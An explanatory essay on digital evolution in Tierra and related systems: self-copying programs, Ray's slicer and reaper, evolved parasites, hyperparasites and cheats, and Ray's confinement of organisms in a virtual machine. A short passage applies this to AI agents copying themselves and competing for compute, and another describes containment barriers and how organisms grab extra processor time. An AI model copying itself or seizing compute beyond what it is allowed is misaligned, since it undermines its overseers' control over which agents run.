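# Digital evolution in Tierra and Avida, and what it shows about software competing for compute

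## What makes a copied program evolve

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, occasionally making errors that later copies inherit. These programs, called digital organisms, compete for memory and for processor time, which determines how many instructions each can execute. The best-known systems are Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, and Avida, which researchers at the California Institute of Technology began in 1993.

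Ray started each run of Tierra with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He had first written it to debug the system. Within the first few million instructions of a run, shorter programs that lacked the copying code usually appeared, some only 45 instructions long. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray called them parasites because they reproduced by running a neighbour's copying code. Nobody had designed them, and changing one bit of the original program is enough to produce the 45-instruction kind.

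People copy other software all the time, and some software copies itself, but it doesn't evolve, because evolution requires more than copying.

### The three conditions

Evolution needs replication, heritable variation and differential success. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, those with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While these principles hold, the population will change.

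Lewontin's requirements for evolution do not include genes or living things. His example is a set of test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and under some conditions the mutants took over. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

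Scarcity is not on the list either. If one of two bacterial strains divides faster, their proportions will change even when they have more broth than they can use. Competition for limited processor time can therefore put programs under selection, but selection can also occur without it.

A replicator is anything that passes on its structure through its copies. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) requires at least a bounded pattern that goes through changes of its own and gives rise to any number of copies that go through the same changes. This excludes things that merely spread, such as red dye in water. The genome of a digital organism is the sequence of instructions that makes it up and that it copies to its offspring. Philosophers of biology also use the term "interactor" for an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole,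 so that what happens to it determines which replicators persist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Units and Levels of Selection*). In a digital organism, one string of instructions is both replicator and interactor. Ray therefore compared it to the early RNA molecules that are thought to have both carried genetic information and done the chemical work.

Fitness is the expected rate at which an organism leaves offspring that can themselves reproduce. Because the rate is an expected one, it doesn't depend on how lucky the organism turns out to be. In an example from Godfrey-Smith's *Evolution and Natural Selection*, an organism with an even chance of ten offspring or none has an expected number of five, although it will never actually have five. In software, a program can divide without leaving offspring that can reproduce. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply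 evolvability?*, searched random Avida programs for ones that could copy themselves and found many that divided into two programs, neither of which could reproduce.

The simplest mathematical model of selection, the replicator dynamics, has two types, A and B, which copy themselves exactly. If A makes up a share p of the population, and the two types leave on average W_A and W_B offspring, then the share of A in the next generation is

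p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B)

Small differences add up quickly under this rule. A type that starts at 1 percent of the population and leaves 10 percent more offspring than its rival becomes the majority after 49 generations.

Real inheritance is noisier, and then Lewontin's three conditions do not quite guarantee change. Godfrey-Smith describes a population of two large and two small individuals. Suppose that the large ones leave three offspring between them and the small ones leave one, but that one of the three is born small. The next generation again has two of each. There was variation, offspring tended to resemble their parents and the large individuals did better, yet nothing changed. The Price equation, a more general description of evolution, shows where the effect went:

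ΔZ̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait, W is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average, and ΔZ̄ is the change in the population's average trait. The first term on the right measures selection. The second measures how far offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. If we score a large individual as 2 and a small one as 1, selection contributes +0.25 in this example and inheritance −0.25, so the average trait does not change. Copying errors supply the variation that selection acts on, but they can also reverse the changes that selection produces.

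### A virus, a file, a timetable and a digital organism

A computer virus copies itself, and some viruses spread further than others, but a virus has no source of heritable variation. Engineers build computer memory to be free of noise, so a virus, like any other program, runs exactly as written. Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Core-Evolution*, knew of no virus that could adapt to a new environment by mutation; its creator had given it all its properties. Viruses were still the standard example of copying without evolving when LaBar and colleagues wrote in 2015. Natural selection does not need variation to be random, as Godfrey-Smith points out, so if people keep modifying the viruses that spread best, the viruses and their programmers together meet the conditions for natural selection, although a virus alone does not.

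If people make exact copies of several versions of an ordinary file, one version may crowd out the rest, as the replicator dynamics describes. After that, nothing more can change, because exact copying never produces a new version.

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, can improve a school timetable. The program holds a few hundred candidate timetables, each a list that assigns classes to rooms and hours. It counts the clashes in each one, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. All three conditions hold and the timetables evolve, but the surrounding program copies them rather than the timetables copying themselves. No change to a timetable can damage the program's ability to copy it. The encyclopedia entry *Introduction to Digital Evolution* uses this difference as a test, counting an organism as self-replicating if a mutation could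 leave it unable to replicate.

A digital organism's genome contains the instructions that do the copying, so a mutation can make copying faster, slower or impossible, or can make it depend on a neighbour, as in Ray's parasites. The way the organism reproduces can therefore evolve, but this does not guarantee large gains in fitness. About 3 percent of the random self-copying programs that LaBar and colleagues tested did not even double their fitness in a thousand generations.

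### Selection by score and selection by survival

Selection also works differently for the timetable and the digital organism. For the timetable, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues compare this with horse breeding and give the example of a walking robot, whose controllers reproduce according to how far the robot gets before it falls. This is artificial selection, and most engineering uses of evolution rely on it. For digital organisms, there is no score. The programs share a machine with limited processor time and memory, and those that get copied before they are removed leave descendants. Lehman and colleagues class this as natural selection.

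Ray thought the difference was decisive and wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". This claim is too strong if "creative" means surprising. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes of unexpected results from 90 that researchers had sent them. In one of their four categories, the experimenter had set a score and evolution met it in a way the experimenter had not intended.

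In a shared machine, the other organisms are part of each program's environment. Ray's 45-instruction parasite cannot reproduce on its own, so a fitness function that tested programs one at a time for their ability to copy themselves would have given it a score of zero. It flourished because there were hosts around it. The experimenter still writes the rules by which the machine allocates processor time and frees memory, and those rules strongly influence which programs do well.

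### Darwin, Core War and VENUS

Programs competed for memory long before Tierra. In August 1961 Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories proposed a game called Darwin, and Douglas McIlroy wrote its referee program, the umpire, that same night. The players' programs shared a stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations. A program could check with the umpire what occupied a location, kill the occupant and claim free space for a copy of itself. Each program also had protected locations, at first up to twenty, and if an attacker probed one of these, control passed to the program it was attacking. The smallest program that could do all of this took about 30 instructions.

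The game lasted a couple of weeks, until Robert Morris wrote a program of 44 memory cells that nobody could beat. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), the inventors' account from Bell Laboratories, describes how it worked. The program found the start of an enemy program and struck a small distance further in. If that worked, it used the same distance on the next enemy. If it hit a protected cell, it changed the distance the next time it had control. New copies started with a distance that had already succeeded.

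The original rules were titled "A Game of Survival and (Hopefully) Evolution", and Morris's program came closest to evolving. Its striking distance varied, copies inherited it, and it affected how well they did. But this was a single number, and the rest of the program stayed fixed. All other improvement came from the players, who read each other's code after every game and rewrote their own.

Core War, which A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984, revived the idea with a simple programming language called Redcode. Two programs share a circular memory and take turns executing one instruction each, until one reaches something it cannot execute and loses. The shortest contestant, Imp, is one instruction that copies itself into the next address and then runs there. If Imp overwrites an opponent's code, the opponent may execute Imp's instruction and become a second Imp. Copying is exact in Core War,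 so a program can multiply and win without evolving.

Steen Rasmussen and colleagues added the missing errors in VENUS, a system that used Redcode's ten basic instructions. Each instruction had some chance of mutating when a program copied it, and the system occasionally started execution at random places. The group seeded some runs with a self-copying program of eight instructions. Like every other program that people had written for VENUS or Core War, it was too fragile for the noise and died out after some generations. Adami adds, in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, that programs trying to copy themselves inevitably overwrote their neighbours, which killed whole populations very quickly.

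Adami, one of Avida's creators, counts the VENUS experiments as unsuccessful. The original report is more favourable. Broken remnants of the self-copying program went on copying single instructions, and in one run of about 18 million executed instructions, two large structures grew out of this process. They consisted mainly of two kinds of instruction, one that copies and one that starts up further execution, which together filled more than a third of memory. The mixture was very stable, but it hardly resembled an organism, because it spread without making a true copy of itself, had no boundary, and mixed with whatever it met. Rasmussen and colleagues conceded that the process got stuck after three transitions and that they could not call it truly open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new adaptations without levelling off. The two accounts are compatible, since individual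 self-copying programs failed in VENUS while a mixture of instructions lasted.

### Why ordinary machine code breaks

Overwriting is easier to fix than fragile code, because a system can stop programs from writing to each other's memory. Programmers call a machine language brittle when so few of the possible programs in it work that a random change to a working program almost always breaks it.

Much of the trouble comes from numbers inside instructions. A typical jump instruction contains the address at which execution should continue. If one bit of that address changes, the processor continues somewhere else, perhaps in the middle of unrelated data. If an instruction is inserted near the beginning of a program, all the addresses that point past it may be wrong. Players of the game Darwin faced a mild form of this problem, because a program that copied itself to a new place also had to correct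 its addresses. Vyssotsky's five-instruction loop for doing so became standard at once.

Numeric operands also make an instruction set far larger than it looks. Redcode has ten basic operations, but Ray counted about 10¹¹ different instructions when he included their addresses and addressing modes. A processor with 32-bit instructions has 2³², or about four billion. Living cells use only 64 codons, the three-letter words of DNA, to specify 20 amino acids. A mutation in ordinary machine code therefore produces one of billions of mostly useless instructions, rather than one of a few meaningful alternatives as in a cell.

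Rasmussen and colleagues proposed a way to measure the problem. Take all the changes that noise could make to a structure, and let β be the fraction that leave its overall function intact. They then scored each structure by the product

N_all · (N_diff − 1) · β

where N_all is the number of interacting instructions and N_diff the number of different kinds among them. A block of one repeated instruction scores zero, because N_diff is 1. The hand-written self-copying program scores close to zero as well, because any change to one of its instructions stops it from replicating and β all but vanishes. Only the evolved mixture did well. The authors expected nearly any program of human design to fail in the same way, which is plausible, since a programmer writing for a noiseless machine has no reason to make code that survives damage.

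Ray's answer was to design a new machine language for Tierra, with 32 instructions and no numbers in them.

### Evolution, or a simulation of it?

Ray said Tierra aimed to "synthesize rather than simulate" life, and most people who work with such systems talk in a similar way. Adami gives the fullest argument, comparing two ways to study a wave with a computer. A program can solve the equations that describe the wave, which creates no wave in the machine, or it can make neighbouring memory cells act on each other like masses joined by springs, so that a disturbance actually travels through the memory. Adami puts digital organisms in the second class because they take up physical memory and physically replicate there, as a computer virus does. Their world is artificial, as is the Petri dish in which a biologist grows real bacteria.

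The philosopher Huneman is more cautious about artificial life simulations. In nature, many causal processes are mixed together, so a simulation that isolates one of them can offer only a candidate explanation of what we observe.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Adami is describing what happens inside the computer, where programs evolve if they meet the three conditions of replication, heritable variation and differing success, while Huneman is concerned with what we may infer about something outside it. Pennock makes much the same point in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007), where he says that Tierra and Avida simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. A parasite in Tierra thus proves that evolution can produce parasites from a self-copying program, but we need separate evidence to know how often it would do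 so under other rules.

That gap matters now that people ask the same questions about AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Anyone who has an agent's files can copy it, and every copy needs compute (processing capacity) to run. Rasmussen and colleagues noted in 1989 that a virus and a user's legitimate programs compete for a computer's resources much as the programs in VENUS did. Whether agents would evolve under such competition depends on the same three conditions, and two of them are in doubt because copies of a model are normally exact and people and companies largely decide which agents run again.

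## Tierra: competition for processor time and memory

Tierra is a virtual computer, a program that imitates a computer, and Ray's organisms are programs that run only inside it. Ray designed its machine language, its rules for allocating memory and processor time, and the errors that disturb copying. Together these determine which programs leave the most offspring.

### Instructions and templates

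A Tierran instruction is five bits long, and all 32 five-bit patterns are valid, so a mutation always turns one valid instruction into another. The new instruction may still be impossible to carry out at that point in the program, for example if it tells an organism to divide before it has built any offspring. The processor then does nothing, records an error and moves on to the next instruction.

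Every organism has its own virtual processor, with four registers that each hold one number, a stack that holds up to ten more, and an instruction pointer that holds the address of the next instruction. Because instructions contain no numbers, a program has to build any number it needs. The ancestor, Ray's original 80-instruction program, makes a 4 by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and shifting the bits left twice, doubling the number each time.

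Jumps also have to work without numbers, so Ray replaced addresses with templates. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If the markers 0001 follow a jump, the system searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and execution continues from there. If it finds none within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it records an error and ignores the jump. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which find each other by complementary shapes rather than by coordinates. Inserting instructions elsewhere in the program does not break such a jump. The nearest match may also lie inside a neighbouring organism, which makes parasites possible.

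Programs in Tierra's original language evolved at the first attempt, so Ray could not tell which of the language's features mattered. Ray (1995) admits this in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* and compares the language with three others that he added in 1992, after a series of meetings at the Santa Fe Institute. Programs evolved in all four. The smallest organisms of each run averaged 35 percent of their ancestor's length in the original language and 60, 48 and 34 percent in the others. Because the languages differed in several ways at once, Ray still could not say which feature was responsible.

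### Memory, the slicer and the reaper

The organisms live in a block of memory that Ray called the soup, usually 60,000 instructions long. Each organism has exclusive write access to the stretch it occupies, but any organism can read or execute the code there. To reproduce, an organism requests a second stretch and builds its offspring in it. When it divides, it loses write access to that stretch, and the offspring gets its own processor.

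The slicer decides how much each of these processors runs. It keeps the organisms in a circular queue and executes a certain number of instructions for each, its time slice, before going on to the next. A newborn enters the queue just ahead of its mother, so all the others get a turn before it does. The length of the slice follows a simple rule:

time slice ∝ L^k

Here L is the organism's size and k is a number that the experimenter chooses, which Ray called the slicer power. To see its effect, suppose that an organism executes c instructions for every instruction it copies. It then needs about cL steps to produce one offspring, where a step is one executed instruction. The number of turns this takes is proportional to

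cL / L^k = c·L^(1−k)

If k is 0, every organism gets the same slice, so one of 40 instructions needs half as many turns to copy itself as one of 80. Values of k below 1 favour small organisms, and values above 1 favour large ones. If k is exactly 1, size cancels out and the rule favours neither. The factor c never cancels out, so an organism that copies in fewer steps reproduces sooner at any value of k.

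The slicer measures an organism's size by the amount of memory allocated to it, which usually equals the length of its genome.

Once organisms occupy a set share of the soup, typically 80 percent, the reaper makes room for newborns by removing organisms from the top of another queue. Newborns join this queue at the bottom and rise as those above them die. An organism that makes an error moves up one place, unless the organism above it has made more errors. An organism that successfully executes either of two error-prone instructions moves down one place, unless the organism below it has made fewer errors. Old organisms and faulty ones therefore tend to die first. The reaper takes away their memory and processor time but leaves their code in the soup.

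Ray introduced two kinds of mutation. The first flips one random bit anywhere in the soup for roughly every 10,000 instructions the system executes. No organism can live forever, because these mutations will eventually destroy it. The second kind flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring start with a copying error. Instructions also misfire occasionally; an instruction that should add 1, for example, might add 2 or nothing. A misfire does not alter the genome directly, but it can cause an organism to build an abnormal offspring.

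### One replication of the ancestor

The ancestor first measures itself. Its first four instructions form the pattern 1111, and the pattern 1110 marks its end. It searches backward for the first pattern and forward for the second, then subtracts one address from the other to get its size, 80 instructions. It requests a block of memory of that size and calls its copy procedure, a separate part of the program that contains a loop.

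Each pass of the loop copies one instruction from mother to offspring. The processor then lowers a counter by one and checks whether the counter has reached zero. If not, it executes four markers that have no effect, moves both the reading and the writing address forward by one, and jumps back to the top, for a total of ten steps. When the counter reaches zero, the program leaves the loop, returns from the copy procedure and divides.

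Ray gives the total as 839 steps, and tracing his annotated listing of the program accounts for all of them:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Measuring itself | 27 |
| Requesting memory and entering the copy loop | 9 |
| Copying 80 instructions (79 passes of ten steps and a last pass of four) | 794 |
| Leaving the copy procedure and dividing | 9 |
| Total | 839 |

Later replications take 813 steps, because the ancestor remembers its size and does not measure itself again.

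About 95 percent of the work is in the copy loop, so a descendant would gain little by measuring itself faster. It can save more time by having fewer instructions to copy or by using fewer steps to copy each one.

A single ancestor and its descendants fill the soup after about 400,000 steps, when there are some 375 organisms, most with an unfinished offspring. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, reports that a laptop with a 20-megahertz processor executed over 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so this stage took about two minutes.

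### From 839 steps to 146

Ray tested how much size and speed mattered by switching mutation off and putting pairs of self-copying organisms into the same soup, under a slicer setting that favoured small ones. Organisms of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted in a stable cycle. An organism of 93 instructions died out against the 79-instruction organism after about 6 million steps. One of 89 instructions lasted less than 1 million steps, even though it was shorter than the 93-instruction organism. It needed about 40 percent more steps than normal to replicate, which harmed it more than a few extra instructions would have.

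The organisms shrank quickly with mutation on and small size favoured. Ray told Kevin Kelly, in an interview for the book *Out of Control*, that he had hoped evolution might get the program down to about 75 instructions. He let it run overnight and found a 22-instruction organism that could copy itself without help from other organisms. A computer science student at MIT, who had read a description of the organism but not its code, tried to write an equivalent by hand and could not get below 31 instructions.

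The 22-instruction organism replicates in 146 steps, 5.75 times fewer than the ancestor. Most of the gain comes from its length, since it has 3.6 times fewer instructions to copy. The rest comes from needing fewer steps per instruction copied, 6.6 over a whole replication compared with the ancestor's 10.5.

The descendant saves instructions by using single markers, whereas the ancestor devotes 48 of its 80 instructions to markers in groups of four. The descendant's copy loop takes six steps instead of ten, and it has no separate copy procedure. Before entering the loop, it stores the address of its own beginning on the stack, and when copying is finished a "return" instruction sends execution back to that address. The instruction to divide comes near the beginning of the program, before any copying has taken place, so on the first pass it fails and causes a harmless error. On the second pass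 the offspring is ready and the instruction works. A human programmer would be unlikely to put it there, but the arrangement saves space.

Ray repeated the experiment, changing only the starting value of the random number generator. In each run, the programs shrank to a minimum size and got no smaller, however long he continued it. The minimum was 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others. He concluded that a population could settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a better design exists.

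### Unrolling the loop

Evolution also produced a way to copy that used less processor time but made the code more complicated. Two of the operations in the copy loop, the test for zero and the jump back to the top, are overhead because they control the loop but copy nothing. Programmers reduce this overhead by unrolling the loop, which means writing out the useful operations several times so that each pass does more work for one test and one jump.

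Ray found an unrolled loop in a 36-instruction organism from the end of a run of 15 billion steps. Each pass of the loop copied three instructions in 18 steps, or six steps per instruction, compared with the ancestor's ten. Copying one instruction takes four steps: the copy itself, one reduction of the counter and two changes of address. Three copies therefore take 12 steps, and the test and the jump add two. The remaining four steps were one useless instruction and three that served another purpose. Without those three, the loop would have taken five steps per instruction copied.

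Such a loop tests the counter only once every three copies, so it stops at the right place only if the genome's length is a multiple of three, as 36 is. The useful operations come in the same order in each of the three repeats, but the additional instructions are scattered unevenly among them. Ray called the code functional but mixed-up, in a style no human would use, and took the irregularity as a sign that the organism's ancestors did not acquire the repeats by duplicating a finished block of code.

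Unrolled loops evolved again in the fourth of Ray's languages and led him to doubt his earlier explanation of why runs stopped at different sizes. He started eight runs with an 82-instruction ancestor, under selection for small size. The runs that ended with larger organisms had mostly evolved unrolled loops, and their organisms used fewer steps to copy each instruction. Ray suggested that these runs had found a different kind of efficiency, rather than failing to reach the best design.

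The last column below multiplies the steps per instruction by the size of the genome, which gives the steps needed for a complete replication.

| Genome size | Instructions copied per pass | Steps per instruction copied | Steps per replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
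| 23 | 1 | 5.04 | 116 |
| 23 | 1 | 5.09 | 117 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

These totals support Ray only in part. The organism of 24 instructions needed fewer steps to reproduce than all three organisms of 23, so the smallest program was not the best, and unrolling the loop once was worth the extra code. But the organism of 43 instructions, which used the fewest steps per instruction copied, took the most steps of all the evolved organisms to produce an offspring. With equal time slices, it reproduces about a third more slowly than the organism of 24. By that measure, its run did get stuck. Ray's new explanation would work better in a soup where k is 1, because there the number of steps per instruction determines how fast an organism reproduces.

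### Getting more processor time

The three additional steps in the 36-instruction organism were part of an adaptation for requesting twice the memory its offspring needed, which was unrelated to efficient copying. The organism correctly measured its length as 36, doubled that number by shifting it one bit to the left, and requested a block of 72 instructions. The offspring filled half of the block, and the other half did nothing useful.

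In this run Ray had set the time slice equal to an organism's size (k = 1) so that neither large nor small organisms would have an advantage. Because the slicer measured size by the block of memory, an organism with 36 instructions of code received as much processor time as one with 72. The doubling also lengthened the copy loop. The loop used the same number as its counter, which now started at 72 although there were only 36 instructions to copy. The counter therefore had to fall by two for each copy, which accounts for the three additional steps in every pass.

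The two adaptations improve different parts of one fraction:

time per offspring = steps needed / steps received per unit of time

Unrolling the loop reduces the number of steps an organism needs, and doubling its memory request increases the number it receives. Ray had both possibilities in mind when he wrote that evolution would produce "more agile access to" memory and processor time as well as "more efficient use of" them. The ancestor needs about ten and a half turns of the slicer's queue to produce an offspring. With the unrolled loop alone, the 36-instruction organism would have needed about five turns for the copying. With the doubled slice as well, it needed about three, even though each copy took six steps instead of five.

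An organism with a double slice also makes all the others wait longer for their turns, whereas one that copies in fewer steps competes better without taking processor time from its neighbours. The advantage of a double slice shrinks as the adaptation spreads, and disappears once every organism has one. By Ray's figures, a population consisting entirely of such organisms would still spend 18 steps where 15 would do, and so produce about a sixth fewer offspring from the same processor time. Each organism would also occupy twice the memory it needed.

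The adaptation still succeeded. Kelly writes that it arose around 11 billion steps into the run and swept through the population. Ray did not follow the run closely and analysed only an organism from its end, so it is unclear whether the unrolled loop or the doubled request came first.

Whether organisms benefit from trying to obtain more processor time depends on the rule that allocates it. If Ray had given every organism the same slice, the doubled request would have added steps and wasted memory without bringing extra time. When he set k above 1, processor time rose more than proportionally with size, and organisms usually grew to several hundred instructions. In one run they passed 23,000. Even with k at 1, populations stayed near the ancestor's size of about 80 instructions for long periods, then jumped to between 400 and 800.

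Organisms gained another way to obtain more processor time when Kurt Thearling and Ray allowed them to run on several processors at once. The ancestor used two, each of which copied half of the genome. Its descendants came to use four, and eventually some used 16, the most the system allowed. They divided the copying as evenly as possible, even when the genome's length was not a multiple of the number of processors. *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* (Ray, 1994) describes this as a gain in efficiency. In terms of the fraction above, however, the organisms mainly received more steps. They needed additional instructions to coordinate their processors, and they reproduced faster because they ran on more of them.

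### Why Ray confined the organisms

Ray gave three reasons for using a virtual computer. The most urgent was safety. Self-copying programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. To a real computer, however, a Tierran organism is only data, like the text in a word processor's file. The second reason was that a virtual computer can move to new hardware, while programs written for a particular machine become obsolete with it. The third was that real machine code is probably too brittle to evolve, in which case, Ray noted, the first two reasons might not matter.

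The safety argument rests on two barriers. The first is that Tierran organisms cannot run outside Tierra, and the second is that ordinary programs probably cannot evolve on real computers. Ray had removed the second barrier inside Tierra by designing a less brittle language in which programs could evolve, so the safety of his own organisms depended entirely on the first. In 1995 he still thought it highly unlikely that digital organisms could evolve on normal computers, but he acknowledged that nobody had tested this.

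By then Ray was planning to run Tierra on many computers connected to the internet, with organisms moving between them in search of spare processor time, which made confinement more complicated. He planned to keep organisms from using the network directly. When an organism executed an instruction to send a message, the Tierra software on its computer, which does not evolve, would pass the message to Tierra on another computer. He compared this with email, where nobody can control the people who write the messages, and some are malicious, but the messages do no damage because they are only data. The comparison holds as long as nothing on the receiving computer runs a message as a program outside Tierra. Ray also planned strict limits on how much each organism could send, and Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

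Ray thought that evolving programs could be harmful even when confined to a virtual computer. He warned that "even the interests of confined digital organisms may conflict with our own", and he wanted to restrict the devices connected to any computer on which they evolved. He also hoped that people would one day breed digital organisms to do useful work. He proposed that breeders remove such a program's ability to replicate before anyone used it, and that it run where nothing would cause mutations, so that it could do its job without evolving further.

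## Parasites, hyperparasites and cheats

When a Tierran organism jumps into a neighbour's code, it runs that code on its own processor with the numbers in its own registers, including the address and size of the genome to copy.

Three kinds of organism evolved that depend on this. A parasite has no working copy procedure and reproduces by running another organism's. When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's code, the hyperparasite captures the parasite's processor and uses it to copy itself. A cheat captures the processor of an organism that needs its neighbours' help to reproduce. The table gives the sizes of the examples Ray analysed.

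| Organism | Instructions | Whose processor it uses | Whose copying code | Whose genome results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 45 | Its own | The host's | The parasite's |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Its own and the parasite's | Its own | The hyperparasite's |
| Cheat | 27 | A cooperating neighbour's | The neighbour's | The cheat's |

Of the three, parasites take the least from other organisms. A parasite runs its host's code during its own turn, so it takes no processor time from the host and harms it only by adding a competitor. Hyperparasites and cheats use processor time that the slicer allocated to other organisms.

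### How one bit produces a parasite

The pattern 1110 marks the ancestor's end and occupies instructions 75 to 78, counting from zero. The copy procedure begins at instruction 40 with the pattern 1100, which also becomes 1110 if a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42. When the mutant searches for its end, it stops too early and calculates its size as 45. It then requests a block of 45 instructions and copies only its first 45, which leaves out almost the whole copy procedure.

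When the parasite tries to call a copy procedure, the system looks for the pattern 1100, finds none in the parasite and searches the surrounding memory. If an ordinary host lies within the search limit, execution moves into the host's copy procedure. This procedure copies whatever the registers point to, in this case the parasite's 45 instructions, and then returns control to the parasite, which divides. The parasite's offspring measure themselves correctly, because the altered pattern now marks their real end.

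Ray's program listing implies that the mutant mother depends on a neighbour too. The mutation that made it mismeasure its own length also removed the marker for its copy procedure, so the mother still has the procedure but can no longer find it.

Although rare in any one birth, the mutation is hard to avoid over a whole run. At Ray's usual rates, a copying error should hit that bit about once in 5,000 to 12,500 births, or once in roughly 4 to 10 million executed steps. Background mutations shorten the wait. This rough estimate fits Ray's observation that parasites typically appear within the first few million steps.

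### What the parasite saves

The parasite runs the ancestor's copy loop, so we can estimate its cost from Ray's figures, which come to about ten steps per instruction copied and 39 for everything else:

ancestor: 10 × 80 + 39 = 839 steps

parasite: 10 × 45 + 39 = 489 steps

With equal time slices, the parasite can therefore produce about 1.7 offspring for every one of the host's. This advantage comes entirely from its shorter genome. The fixed 39 steps reduce the advantage slightly. Without them, the ratio would be 80 to 45, or nearly 1.8.

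The parasite's advantage disappears when time slices are proportional to size. If each organism gets as many steps per turn as it has instructions, the ancestor needs about 10.5 turns to reproduce and the parasite 10.9. The parasite is slightly slower because it has the same overhead but fewer steps per turn, and it still has to find a host.

Ray studied the ecology of parasites in detail only with the slicer set to favour organisms with short genomes, so his studies are a poor guide to how common parasites would be under a size-neutral rule.

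### From immunity to cheating

The first resistant hosts were 79 instructions long, one fewer than the ancestor. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of one 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then quickly died out, whereas with the ancestor as host it survived indefinitely. With mutation on, 79-instruction organisms sometimes dominated the soup for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Ray did not explain the immunity. One possibility is that the hosts changed both the marker on their copy procedure and their own call to that marker, so that existing parasites searched for a pattern the hosts no longer had.

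A parasite of 51 instructions got round the immunity, though how it did so is again unknown. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. When Ray tested it with the immune host, the two coexisted in a stable cycle. Fourteen other parasites of 51 instructions could not invade the same host, so its success depended on its particular sequence rather than its length.

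The hyperparasite is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. Two changes explain its success. First, its copy procedure jumps back into the hyperparasite's reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. Second, it measures itself again after every replication, whereas the ancestor measures itself only once.

A parasite that calls this procedure never gets control back. Its processor continues into the hyperparasite's self-measurement code, which loads the hyperparasite's address and size into the processor's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

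Write protection does not help the parasite, because the hyperparasite never writes to the parasite's memory. The parasite's processor changes its own registers when it jumps into the hyperparasite's code and executes it. The trap also takes little extra computation. Measuring itself again would take the ancestor 26 steps, about 3 percent of a replication, and the hyperparasite probably needs a similar number. The hyperparasite gains the use of every processor it captures, and it can still reproduce when there are no parasites.

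Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions, which Ray called social, then came to dominate. They could reproduce only in groups. When such an organism finishes a replication, it jumps back to measure itself again, but the marker it searches for is at the end of its genome rather than the beginning. This works only if a similar organism lies just before it in memory. The jump then lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution runs off the end of the neighbour and into the beginning of the first organism, where it needs to be.

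Ray thought that cooperation spread because it allowed smaller genomes. The social organisms were 24 percent shorter than the ancestor, partly because they used three markers per template instead of four. Three markers give only eight patterns, while the ancestor had templates at twelve sites. The organisms could use some patterns for two purposes by catching each other's jumps.

Their cooperation could be exploited because execution had to pass between two organisms. A cheat of 27 instructions evolved that sat between them. When a neighbour's processor passed through, the cheat loaded its own address and size into the registers, then sent execution into the next social organism, past the point where that organism would have measured itself. The social organism's copying code then copied the cheat. Ray called cheats hyper-hyperparasites because they exploited descendants of hyperparasites.

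The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions, or three and a half days at the speed of Ray's laptop. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Ray put known genotypes together to test immunity and the parasites' ability to get around it. He explained how the code of the social organisms and the cheats worked, but did not test whether the extinction of the parasites had led to cooperation. Relatedness may have helped cooperation evolve, as he argued, but the advantage of being smaller could also have been enough once neighbours happened to be similar.

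### Hosts and parasites together

Ray switched mutation off to study populations without evolution. He also had to require organisms to copy themselves exactly, because parasites tended to scramble genomes, which kept evolution going even without mutation.

Under these conditions, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in turn, much as the Lotka–Volterra equations describe for predators and prey. Parasites multiply quickly while hosts are common, and take over memory that hosts would otherwise occupy. As hosts become scarce, more parasites are too far from a copy procedure to find one, because the search limit of 200 to 400 instructions covers only about two and a half to five host lengths in each direction. Their calls fail and count as errors, so the reaper removes them sooner, which limits their numbers and lets the hosts recover even if no host is immune.

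Hosts also stayed more diverse when parasites were present. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 sizes and let it run for 30 million steps, after which only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with the same hosts plus the 45-instruction parasite, 15 host sizes survived, along with the parasite.

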